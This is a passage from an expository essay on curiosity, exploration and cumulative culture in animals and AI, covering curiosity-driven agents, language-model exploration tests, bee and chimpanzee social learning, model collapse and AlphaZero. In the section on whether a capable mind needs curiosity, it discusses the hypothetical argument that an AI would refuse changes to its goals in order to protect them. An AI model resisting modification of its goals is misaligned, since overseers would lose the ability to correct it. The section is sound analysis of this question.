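In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games. The agents didn't receive the game's score, yet they scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network represented the images. In *Breakout*, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks. Breaking more bricks creates less familiar patterns, while running out of lives brings back the original wall. The agents could already predict that wall, so they learned to avoid losing. When curious agents controlled both sides in *Pong*,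 the rallies eventually became long enough to break the software.

These results probably make curiosity look more useful than it would be outside games. Burda and colleagues attribute the high scores to game designers usually making progress lead to something new. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

Curiosity helps most when other rewards are rare. In one of the study's environments, a maze of nine rooms, the only task reward was in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that also received a reward for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time.

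The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* presents a similar problem, because the player may have to take hundreds of steps between one reward and the next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried a different intrinsic reward on it. Their method uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and converts each image into a set of numbers. Gradient descent trains the second to produce the same numbers from the images the agent has seen. The second network imitates the first well on familiar kinds of image but badly on new ones, so the intrinsic reward for an image x is

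i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the first network's output and f̂(x) is the second's. The numbers themselves have no useful meaning. They only give the second network something to learn, so that its failures reveal what is new.

The table shows average scores on four games in which rewards are rare. All the agents also received the game's own rewards.

| Player | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Venture* | *Private Eye* | *Pitfall!* |
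|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Agent with a reward for errors in predicting what comes next | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| Agent without an intrinsic reward | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation exceeded the average human score on two of these games and fell far short on the others. Even in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it was poor at exploration that required a long plan. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The player has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving easier doors shut and giving up the immediate reward for opening them. The agents were good at finding out what nearby objects did, but they rarely saved the keys.

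### The noisy television

The agent rewarded for errors in predicting what comes next did worse on *Montezuma's Revenge* than the agent with no intrinsic reward. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in after its next move. Practice didn't make the outcome predictable, so the agent kept receiving intrinsic reward for its errors.

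Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment about an agent that finds a television showing random static. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it may watch forever. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in the nine-room maze and let agents change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

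Random network distillation was meant to solve this problem. The first network always gives the same output for the same image, so there is always a right answer for the second network to learn. But static keeps producing images that the agent has never seen, so it can still be novel. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time. An agent trained with random network distillation received its largest intrinsic rewards for watching. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared such an agent with one trained to reach a specified goal. The agent trained with random network distillation spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, but its success rate fell only slightly more, by about 11% compared with 8%.

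In principle, it is better to reward the agent for learning than for error. Suppose an agent's prediction error in a new room falls from 10 to 6 and then to 4. It would receive 4 for the first improvement and 2 for the second. In front of the static, the error would stay at 10, so the agent would receive nothing and could leave. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind in 1991, but such methods take a lot of computation and are hard to use with large networks.

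An animal that spent all day watching leaves move in the wind would starve, so selection would presumably favour curiosity that fades when there is nothing more to learn. This is a reason to expect evolved curiosity to be more selective than a simple attraction to surprise. An agent trained simply to seek surprise does explore, but it also wastes time in ways few animals could survive.

### How well language models explore

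A language model doesn't have to explore while it learns to predict human text, although that text contains many explanations of when exploring is worthwhile. Recent experiments have tested whether models use this knowledge.

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave language models three kinds of search problem. In the first, a model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at different places. The curve had many moderate peaks and one very high, narrow one. In the second, the model explored a tree in which some branches offered good rewards early but improved little later, while others started badly but led to the best rewards. In the third, it had to set a list of variables to true or false to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible.

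The researchers compared the models with simple programs a few lines long. The program for the hidden curve, for example, used 80% of its queries on points scattered across the whole range and the rest on points near the best one it had found. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5, without its reasoning mode, as a proportion of the highest possible reward.

| Problem | Questions allowed | GPT-5 | Simple program |
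|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 36 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Hidden curve | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Branching tree | 36 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Branching tree | 48 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Branching tree | 60 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Hidden conditions | 36 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Hidden conditions | 48 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 did worse than the simple program every time, and on the curve it did worse with 48 questions than with 36. These figures come from one example of each problem, but tests on 50 examples showed the same overall pattern. JafariRaviz and colleagues found that a smaller model tended to settle on an early peak or branch and stay there.

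Splitting the same number of questions among several separate attempts and taking the best result improved the models' performance. The researchers had proved that splitting them couldn't improve on the best possible single attempt, so the gain suggests that the models were wasting questions by committing too early, and that starting again forced them to look elsewhere.

Other studies use *multi-armed bandits*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options that pay out at unknown rates, like slot machines. The choice between the two bushes is a simple case. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models tend to stick with whatever has paid best so far. In *TextBandit* (2025), four small models chose the best option between 25.4% and 89.2% of the time. The model with the highest score had 4 billion weights, while a model from the same family with 8 billion scored 37.5%. The researchers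 had stopped the models from reasoning step by step, which may have affected some more than others.

The wording of a problem can also affect how a model explores. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that a model's associations with the words in a problem can bias its exploration. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that more explicit instructions made GPT-4 explore more efficiently. A model may therefore be able to explore but not do so unless the wording prompts it. Similarly, GPT-4o often identified what a character didn't know but failed to use this to predict the character's behaviour.

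Training can also improve exploration. In *When Greedy Wins*, models trained on bandit problems handled new kinds of bandit and games six times as long. Models trained by reinforcement learning handled new kinds more reliably than models trained on examples of good play. Some researchers have also added intrinsic rewards to the training of language models. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) cites two such methods published in 2026, including one by Runpeng Dai and colleagues, who describe it as curiosity-driven.

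GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may explore much better. The results are still evidence that a model can learn a great deal, including about curiosity, without exploring well itself.

### Whether a capable mind needs the drive

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares agrees that a capable AI would have to behave in some of the ways that curiosity makes people behave. For example, it would need to notice when something surprised it and investigate until it could explain what had happened. But he likewise separates this behaviour from the drive that produces it in people and from valuing discovery for its own sake, and he denies that an AI that behaved this way would therefore have either. Similarly, a robot that fetches coffee has to keep out of the way of trucks, but it can do so without fearing death,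 simply because a wrecked robot can't fetch coffee.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, would most likely calculate the value of information instead of feeling curious. They think such a mind could still make discoveries that are impossible to plan, such as finding treasure under an odd patch of ground that a person might dig up out of pure curiosity. It could learn from past cases that such investigations are sometimes worthwhile. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, but investigating odd patches of ground only when this takes little effort, and revise the policy as it learned more.

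This reply also addresses the worry that the calculation would take too long, since a mind can follow an effort-saving policy without enjoying it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity isn't especially well suited to finding useful knowledge, because it evolved long before science. People were long satisfied with stories about Thor throwing lightning, and students are often bored by the mathematics that explains it.

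They also argue that a mind without the drive would have no reason to add it. Few people would take a pill that made them love opening car doors, even though opening them is useful. They are less convincing when they suggest that an AI which began with a drive might replace it with something more efficient. They themselves argue that an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to protect its curiosity. They allow for this by limiting the suggestion to AIs that have no preference for seeking information out of feeling.

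In a comment on Soares's post, the writer Gwern Branwen lists conditions that make curiosity useful. The environment must be somewhat unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that there is nothing to learn. The creature must be able to remember what it discovers, act on it, and live long enough to benefit. This is why plants aren't curious and the young are more curious than the old. The example of the bushes fits the condition about living long enough, since trying the new bush was worthwhile only when the animal had more than two turns left.

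Gwern argues that machines may not need individual curiosity even when these conditions hold. A kitten has to play because the genome can't pass on an adult cat's hunting skills, but engineers can copy a trained robot's weights into a new body. Robots can also share what they discover. Suppose 1,000 robots in turn each make one visit to the bushes. None would gain by trying the new bush for itself. But if the first robot tries it and shares the result, that robot loses 0.4 units on average and the other 999 gain an average of 0.4 each, so the group gains about 399 units. A robot still has to explore, but a central program can choose which one.

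The robots could even be the opposite of curious. Gwern suggests assigning each robot a theory of the world, with likelier theories going to more robots, and having it act as though its theory were certainly true. If there is a 20% chance that the new bush is good, about 200 of the 1,000 robots will go straight to it, and the shared model will learn from the result. This is wasteful in such a simple case, where one robot would be enough, but it produces exploration without any robot seeking information. Gwern adds that a machine can learn from data about humans, who may have already done much of the exploring through their mistakes and experiments.

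Another commenter replies that powerful AIs will probably have a drive to explore unless people work hard to prevent it. A superintelligence could plan its investigations, but an AI has to become superintelligent first, and a reward for curiosity during training would help it improve its abilities by practising on its own. The nine-room maze supports this, because agents without an intrinsic reward never got far enough to learn anything. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, saying that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information.

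It is less clear whether the drive would last. In the Atari experiments, agents trained with random network distillation often kept jumping over a moving skull after they had collected all the points they could reliably get, perhaps because such dangerous situations were rare in their experience. But the training program was still giving them an intrinsic reward. If engineers removed that reward and continued training, the habit might disappear where it lowered the agent's score, as Byrnes expects to happen with sympathy, but training would not tend to remove it elsewhere.

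The reply applies less well to language models, which acquired most of their abilities from human text and so could become capable without much exploration of their own. They tend to commit too early on search problems, as one would expect if they had skipped that exploration. The reply would apply better to systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, especially if they have to discover things that nobody has written down.

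The case for a drive to explore is stronger for evolved animals. They have limited memories, can't share experience directly and must act before they understand much. The simulated agents did best with a reward for novelty under these same conditions. The drive is therefore likely to be common among intelligent animals. Exploration itself may be nearly universal among them, but a species that came to understand its world very well could perhaps keep exploring without the drive.

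### Boredom

Boredom seems similarly useful because it keeps an animal from doing the same thing forever. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could again get this benefit by calculation, exploring while it expected to find something sufficiently better, then sticking with the best option. In the bush example, the animal makes one trial and then has no reason to change again.

If Anyone Builds It gives a simplified example, not meant as a prediction, of a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible recipe once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. A human would find such a life unbearably dull, but the superintelligence would not be making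 a mistake, because variety was never one of its goals.

This is a good answer to the claim in Weird Things that designed minds would do badly without play and boredom, but it assumes that the best cheesecake stays the best. In the foraging experiment, the food moved every time the agent ate, so the agent had to keep exploring all its life. If a new kind of bush replaced the untried one every hundred turns, the animal would gain by trying it each time. A mind in a changing world would have to keep checking alternatives, but it could do so on a schedule, without getting bored with what it already had.

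## Bumblebees, chimpanzees and language models: cumulative culture

What an animal learns by exploring is lost when it dies unless others have learned it too. Biologists call behaviour *culture* if animals learn it from one another and it lasts in a population, and many species have culture in this sense. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge or technique that a population improves over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. For example, nobody could build a radio telescope without the work of thousands of earlier people on metals, electricity and mathematics. If technology needs cumulative culture, the number of technological species in the universe depends on how readily such culture evolves.

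### The ratchet

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea of cumulative culture to 1714, when Bernard Mandeville credited inventions to time and collective effort more than to individual genius. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, which turns forwards but not back. One person improves a tool, others copy it accurately enough to keep the improvement, and the next inventor starts from there. Tomasello thought that apes also invent useful things but copy one another too poorly to keep them. *The elephant in the room* describes imitation and innovation as the two drivers of this process and says that research has concentrated on imitation.

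The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance more to cumulative culture than to individual intelligence. Some of his evidence comes from stranded explorers such as Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Nardoo is poisonous without proper preparation, and the explorers seem to have left out some steps. The Yandruwandha didn't need to understand the chemistry, because they could copy what had worked for their elders.

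Whether other animals have cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. A loose definition requires one useful change after another to spread by social learning. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) gives several animal examples. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began to wash sand off sweet potatoes in fresh water. Within a decade macaques were dipping them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the flavour, and by the 1980s some were digging pools in secluded places where others couldn't steal the food. Pairs of homing pigeons also found more efficient routes when researchers kept replacing one bird in the pair with a newcomer.

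But a single pigeon could in theory have found the best route, and the strict definition of cumulative culture, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed in 1996, requires behaviour that no individual could have invented. Thornton and Mesoudi's *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues* rejects the claim that cumulative culture is uniquely human, but the dispute is mostly about the strict kind.

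The strict kind of cumulative culture is hard to test for. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, point out that if a group solves a puzzle in an hour and a lone individual fails, the group may only have learned faster, and the individual might have succeeded with more time. Researchers would ideally give a lone animal its whole life to try, which is practical with a bee but not with a chimpanzee.

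### Bumblebees and the two-step box

Bridges and her colleagues built a box with sugar solution under a clear lid. A bee could turn the lid by pushing a red tab, but it first had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days, and a third for 72 hours over 24 days, but no bee opened one. Training a bee to open the box took about two days, and the bees wouldn't touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward beneath it.

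Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside trained ones for at most 13 hours. Five of them learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab. Alex Thornton, a biologist who took no part in the study, acknowledged in Prothom Alo's *Not just humans* that the sample was small but thought the result was clear.

The five may have learned in a simple way. Some trained bees pushed the tabs in two separate moves, while others squeezed through the gap between the tabs and moved both together. Ten of the fifteen observers had a partner that squeezed, and all five learners came from those ten. If the technique made no difference, this would happen about 8% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Bridges and colleagues think that a bee following close behind a squeezing partner ended up squeezing too, and so performed the action without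 having to imitate it. Squeezing also brings the first step closer to the reward, which makes the two easier to associate.

*Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which bumblebees learned to associate other bees with food, as Pavlov's dog learned to associate a metronome with food. When researchers paired other bees with something bitter instead, the bumblebees avoided whatever those bees were near. This suggests that learning from others needs no special mechanism, so it could evolve in any animal that learns by association and lives near its own kind.

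The control colonies had a fair chance to discover the solution. An earlier study found that bumblebees forage for about eight days on average, so the tests lasted longer than most bees' foraging lives. However, the researchers chose especially keen foragers as observers, and Bridges and colleagues accept that one bee in a million might solve the box alone.

The experiment is good evidence that an insect can learn from others what it almost certainly couldn't invent. It doesn't show culture accumulating, because people designed the solution and taught it to the first bees. Wild bumblebees have little chance to accumulate culture, since their colonies in temperate regions last only a year and the queens that start the next colonies may have learned little from experienced foragers. Bridges and colleagues suggest looking for cumulative culture in honeybees and stingless bees, because their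 colonies can last for years.

### Chimpanzees and the peanut machine

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, ran a similar test on 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave each of two groups a machine that released peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole, and let the drawer go back. About 75 balls lay around each machine.

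No chimpanzee worked the machine in three months. They wanted the peanuts, since both groups broke the lid off in the first week. The researchers left the machines in place for another eight months, and keepers never found a ball inside. The team then trained one female from each group and ran 39 two-hour sessions with each group. Fourteen other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after being close by for at least nine successes.

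To test whether the chimpanzees had learned by watching each other, the researchers checked the order in which they learned against records of who had watched whom. In the best model, each success a chimpanzee saw raised its rate of learning by at least 46% of the rate for learning alone. The estimate was so imprecise that anything from 18.5% to 100% of the learning could have been social. Watching also wasn't enough for every chimpanzee, as one called Renate saw 406 successes and never worked the machine.

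The two stages also differed in ways that could have helped the chimpanzees. During the sessions, the machine was attached to the mesh of their indoor quarters, people threw balls into the enclosure, and an experimenter delivered the peanuts. Most of the videos from the first stage were stolen. These problems weaken the comparison somewhat, but eleven months of failure would still be unlikely to end by coincidence just after a trained chimpanzee appeared.

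Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Claudio Tennie accept that apes learn from one another, but question what they learn. An ape might learn from a companion that balls are important and that the drawer is where to use them, then work out the movements itself. Sceptics call everything apes can work out in this way their *zone of latent solutions*. Only *know-how copying*, learning how to perform the action itself, would let a population go beyond it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think their chimpanzees went beyond it, but leave open whether the animals copied know-how or combined simpler clues.

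*Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn the skill even after people demonstrated it in full. The sample was very small, and chimpanzees may learn better from one another than from humans. But making a sharp flake requires a precise blow at the right angle, which is harder to work out from clues than putting a ball in a drawer.

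Copying ability may not be the main difference between chimpanzees and humans. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Van Leeuwen says that humans readily adopt behaviour that seems to have no purpose, while chimpanzees mostly don't. A learner who copied every step in preparing nardoo would have kept the ones that seemed pointless.

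### Know-how and open-ended culture

Researchers also disagree about how much human culture depends on copying know-how. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that copying matters less than most of them think. No fixed procedure will make a stone handaxe, for example, because stones differ in shape and the maker has to adjust to each one. People learn such skills largely by practising in surroundings that earlier generations have arranged for them, with tools, materials and experienced workers at hand.

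Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, reply that this shows only that copying isn't enough. Words have arbitrary sounds, so a child who couldn't copy them could hardly learn a spoken language, or any skill that people teach through language. They partly agree with Sterelny about handaxes. The evidence suggests that copying didn't play a major role in the earliest ones, but later handaxes, from about 800,000 years ago, are more likely to have depended on it. They accept that the archaeological question remains open, and their argument about language is more convincing.

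A third view is that human culture is special because it is open-ended, not because it involves copying or accumulation. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compare culture with other ways parents affect their offspring, including chemical marks on DNA that change how genes work. They conclude that accurate transmission and cumulative change both occur outside humans. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives the example of leafcutter ants. A young queen starts a new colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically different from wild fungus. But all these processes eventually reach a limit, whereas human culture seems able to keep developing.

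Morgan suggests that the difference is in how people plan. Making breakfast involves getting out the pots, cooking and serving. Each of these is a goal with its own steps, some of which have steps of their own. People can learn and remember very long sequences like this, so there is almost no limit to what they can pass on. Other animals may not be able to imagine such sequences or the goals within them. The bees fit this idea, since they could barely manage two steps, but they are hardly a fair comparison with humans. The hypothesis would be easier to judge if researchers measured how many nested steps apes, crows and children can learn from a demonstration.

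Morgan and Feldman's conclusion fits the animal evidence better than the older claim that only humans have cumulative culture. If bees and ants have some of the ingredients of cumulative culture, small improvements may accumulate on many planets. Technology requires a culture that keeps accumulating improvements after the first few, so we now have to explain how that happens.

### How many learners a skill needs

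In 2004 Henrich published a model of how a population could lose skills because it was too small. Suppose that N young people all try to copy the most skilled adult. Most do worse than the adult, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake. The most likely result is α below the adult's skill, and β measures how widely the results are spread. Henrich assumed that they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The best of N results is then, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the most likely one. That best learner becomes the model for the next generation, so average skill changes each generation by

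Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners to choose the next model from. The table shows the result if α is 7, β is 1 and the best adult has a skill of 100.

| Learners | Expected skill of the best learner | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| 100 | 98.2 | −1.8 |
| 616 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100.5 | +0.5 |
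| 10,000 | 102.8 | +2.8 |

Skill grows only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 616 here. An easier skill (α = 3) requires only 12 learners, while a slightly harder one (α = 8) requires about 1,674. A shrinking population should therefore lose its most difficult skills first and keep the simple ones.

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and archaeological remains suggest that the islanders later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich used the model to argue that too few people remained in contact to maintain the more difficult techniques.

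Critics dispute both the history and the mathematics. The anthropologist Dwight Read argues that climate and how often people moved camp explain hunter-gatherers' tools better than population size does. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that the evidence shows no consistent link between the two. Henrich and others have replied. Nichols and colleagues connect such criticisms with a problem in an earlier model of Henrich's, which contrasted social learning with learning from the environment but counted other people as part of the environment.

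The equation also depends heavily on everyone identifying and learning from the best adult. If each learner copied an adult at random, the ln N term would disappear and skill would fall by about 6.4 each generation in the example, however large the population. In reality, people probably know some of the more skilled adults but not the best one on the continent. N should therefore be the number of people in contact with one another, which can be much smaller than the whole population.

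Some experiments support the general idea behind Henrich's model. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed groups of 2 to 16 people how to make a simple and a complex tool in a computer game. Larger groups were less likely to lose what they had learned and more likely to improve on it. So the model plausibly describes one influence on culture. Its threshold of 616 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured α and β for a real skill over many generations.

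### Whether cumulative culture was an accident

Powell expects minds to evolve repeatedly but cumulative culture only rarely. She told Carroll that this rarity is the closest she can come to a biological explanation of why we see no sign of aliens. She doesn't think individual humans are smarter than dolphins, and attributes the difference in what the two species have achieved to cumulative culture.

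Her main evidence is that cumulative culture took off late. By her account, people had language, imitation, cooperation and an understanding of other minds for hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps more than a million, before their culture began to accumulate strongly. For 99% of their history they had no more effect on their surroundings than other social predators. For tens of thousands of years there may have been only about 20,000 people in the world, few enough that they could easily have died out.

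Powell adds that cumulative culture needs perhaps 30 or 40 separate adaptations, many of which evolved for other reasons. Free hands are an example. She thinks our ancestors evolved to walk upright because it was an efficient way to travel, and their descendants didn't make much use of their hands for delicate work until millions of years later.

However, Henrich's model offers another explanation of the delay. If skill grows only when enough people are in contact, a species could have every necessary ability and still make little progress until its groups became large or well connected. After that, better techniques would support more people, who would improve the techniques further. A late start would then be normal for any species in the same position, if it survived that long. If Moore and Tennie are right that the later handaxes depended on copying, those handaxes are also evidence against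 a sudden beginning.

So the delay is weaker evidence for an accident than Powell suggests. The list of adaptations is better evidence, because bees, crows, dolphins and chimpanzees each have some of them, but only one lineage seems to have combined them all. Because of the observer selection effect, though, we can't tell from a single success how rare that combination is. In the strict sense, cumulative culture is a poor candidate for a predicted universal, but it is a much better candidate for a trait that every technological species would have, at least if its members live no longer than we do.

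### Language models as cultural technology

A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written down. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argue that people should therefore stop thinking of these models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A language model summarises what many people have written, much as a price summarises what many buyers and sellers know. On this view, a model can change society greatly, as printing did, without discovering anything.

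Gopnik, a psychologist who studies children, had made the contrast between transmission and discovery more explicit in a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. In one test, they asked children, adults and language models of the time how to draw a circle without a compass, using one of three objects. A ruler is the most closely associated with a compass, but only a teapot with a round base would work. The children and adults usually chose the teapot, while the models did so less reliably. Gopnik and her colleagues concluded that the models were good at passing on conventional knowledge, but that discovering something new requires actively searching for the truth about the world.

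Those models are now old, and the mathematics of 2026 is a much harder test for this view. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that the company also used for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the results include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

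Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that nobody had proved it before. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and other mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

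If even a few of the important results are correct and new, these systems do more than transmit existing knowledge. A library contains the premises of many unproved theorems but doesn't prove them. A defender of the cultural view could object that the systems' proofs depend on centuries of human mathematics, but so does the work of every human mathematician, and cumulative culture works by building on inherited knowledge.

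Farrell and Gopnik's view holds up better where answers are difficult to check. A system can check its mathematics on a computer and reject its failures, but a claim about nutrition or metalworking needs an experiment. Text also leaves out some of what people know. It contains instructions for making handaxes but not the feel of a good blow, which people learn through practice. A model trained only on text therefore inherits what people managed to put into words, including their mistakes.

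### Agents that learn to imitate

Since language models train on human behaviour from the start, they can't show whether a learner would come to imitate others for its own benefit. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kamal Ndousse and colleagues put agents in a simulated world with experts who already knew the task. The agents could learn from the experts but usually didn't. They began to when the researchers also trained them to predict what they would see next. Some then acquired skills that agents training alone had not learned, much as the bees did.

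In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. An expert showed the route but sometimes disappeared, so an agent that remembered the route earned more reward than one that only followed the expert. The trained agents could learn a new route from a human player and repeat it after the player had gone, although their training had used no human data.

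These experiments show that gradient descent can produce social learning when the environment contains an expert worth copying. The expert's presence wasn't enough, though. The researchers also had to add a prediction task or make the expert disappear at the right times. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Jonathan Cook and colleagues, 2024), each generation of agents learned from the previous one as well as from its own exploration. These agents eventually did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. All of these tasks were simple, so the results are evidence that machines can accumulate skill this way, but not that they could do it without limit.

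### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero became one of the strongest players in the world at chess, shogi and Go. David Silver and colleagues (2018) gave it only the rules, with no human games to study. For each position, its neural network rates the possible moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays against itself in this way, and gradient descent trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the final result. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

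AlphaZero's training works as a ratchet within a single learner, because the search finds improvements and the network retains them. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, in a 1,000-game match, winning 155 games and losing 6. Within a board game, at least, AlphaZero is roughly the long-lived solitary learner that the cultural brain simulations couldn't represent.

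Human examples can become unnecessary after an early stage. In 2017 the same team trained two versions of an earlier Go program, one by predicting human experts' moves and the other by playing against itself. The first was stronger at first, but the second overtook it within a day. The second version rediscovered many of the standard sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later favored some that people hadn't used.

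AlphaZero still depended heavily on human culture, because people invented the games, the search method and the computers. Board games are also unusually easy to learn alone, because the rules never change, each game is short and the result is always clear. A creature trying to discover metalworking by itself would need ore, fuel and years of failed attempts. So AlphaZero's success disproves the claim that expert skill must come from other minds, but it doesn't show that a solitary creature could develop technology in the physical world.

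Such a system's discoveries can pass back into human culture. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network and used them to choose chess positions for four grandmasters to study. All four then solved similar positions better than before.

### Training on the output of other models

Engineers can copy a network's weights exactly, so a skill stored in them need not decline. Exact copying would make α zero in Henrich's equation, and a single copy would preserve the skill. But if each new model learns from text that the previous one wrote, the copying becomes imperfect again.

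Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated this for several generations. The text got worse over the generations, which researchers call *model collapse*. A passage that began with medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the end.

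When each language model learns from text generated by the previous one, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions some unusual fact, and a model generates a thousand sentences for its successor. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions it, in which case the successor can't learn it from that text. These chance losses add up over the generations, along with the errors each model introduces.

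The degradation was much milder when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that it can also stay small if new text is added to the old text instead of replacing it. In a simple mathematical model, they showed that replacing the text makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, reaching ten times the first generation's error after ten. If the text accumulates instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation. Human libraries work in a similar way, since adding a bad book doesn't remove the good ones.

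Keeping old text prevents decline, but improvement also requires a way to choose the better results. Collapse resembles Henrich's model when learners copy at random, because nothing then makes up for what is lost in copying. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that models could benefit from machine-generated data when a checker, even an imperfect one, selected the better examples. The rules of the game provide this selection for AlphaZero, and Lean can provide it for a mathematical system. Most subjects people write about have no checker as reliable as either.

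## Evolved and gradient-trained networks on the same problem

Animals and language models differ in their surroundings as well as in the process that shaped them. Researchers can isolate the effect of the process by training two artificial networks on the same problem, one by mutation and selection and the other by gradient descent.

### How mutation can measure a slope

Gradient descent uses calculus to find how a network's score depends on each weight. *Evolution strategies*, a family of training methods, estimate this dependence by scoring many slightly mutated copies of the network. They then move the original weights towards the mutations that scored well.

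Suppose a network has a single weight, x, and its score is f(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest when x is 3. The network starts at x = 0. A mutant at +0.1 scores −8.41 and a mutant at −0.1 scores −9.61. The scores differ by 1.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is 6. The derivative, −2(x − 3), is also 6 at x = 0. With a step size of 0.1, both methods move the weight to 0.6.

The same approach works approximately for any smooth score if the mutations are small. Let ε be a random mutation with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Then

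f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + εf′(x)

If we multiply both sides by ε and average over many mutants, the term with f(x) disappears, because the mutations average zero. The average of ε² is σ², so

f′(x) ≈ average of [ε × f(x + ε)] ÷ σ²

In the example, the average is 0.06 and σ² is 0.01, which again gives 6.

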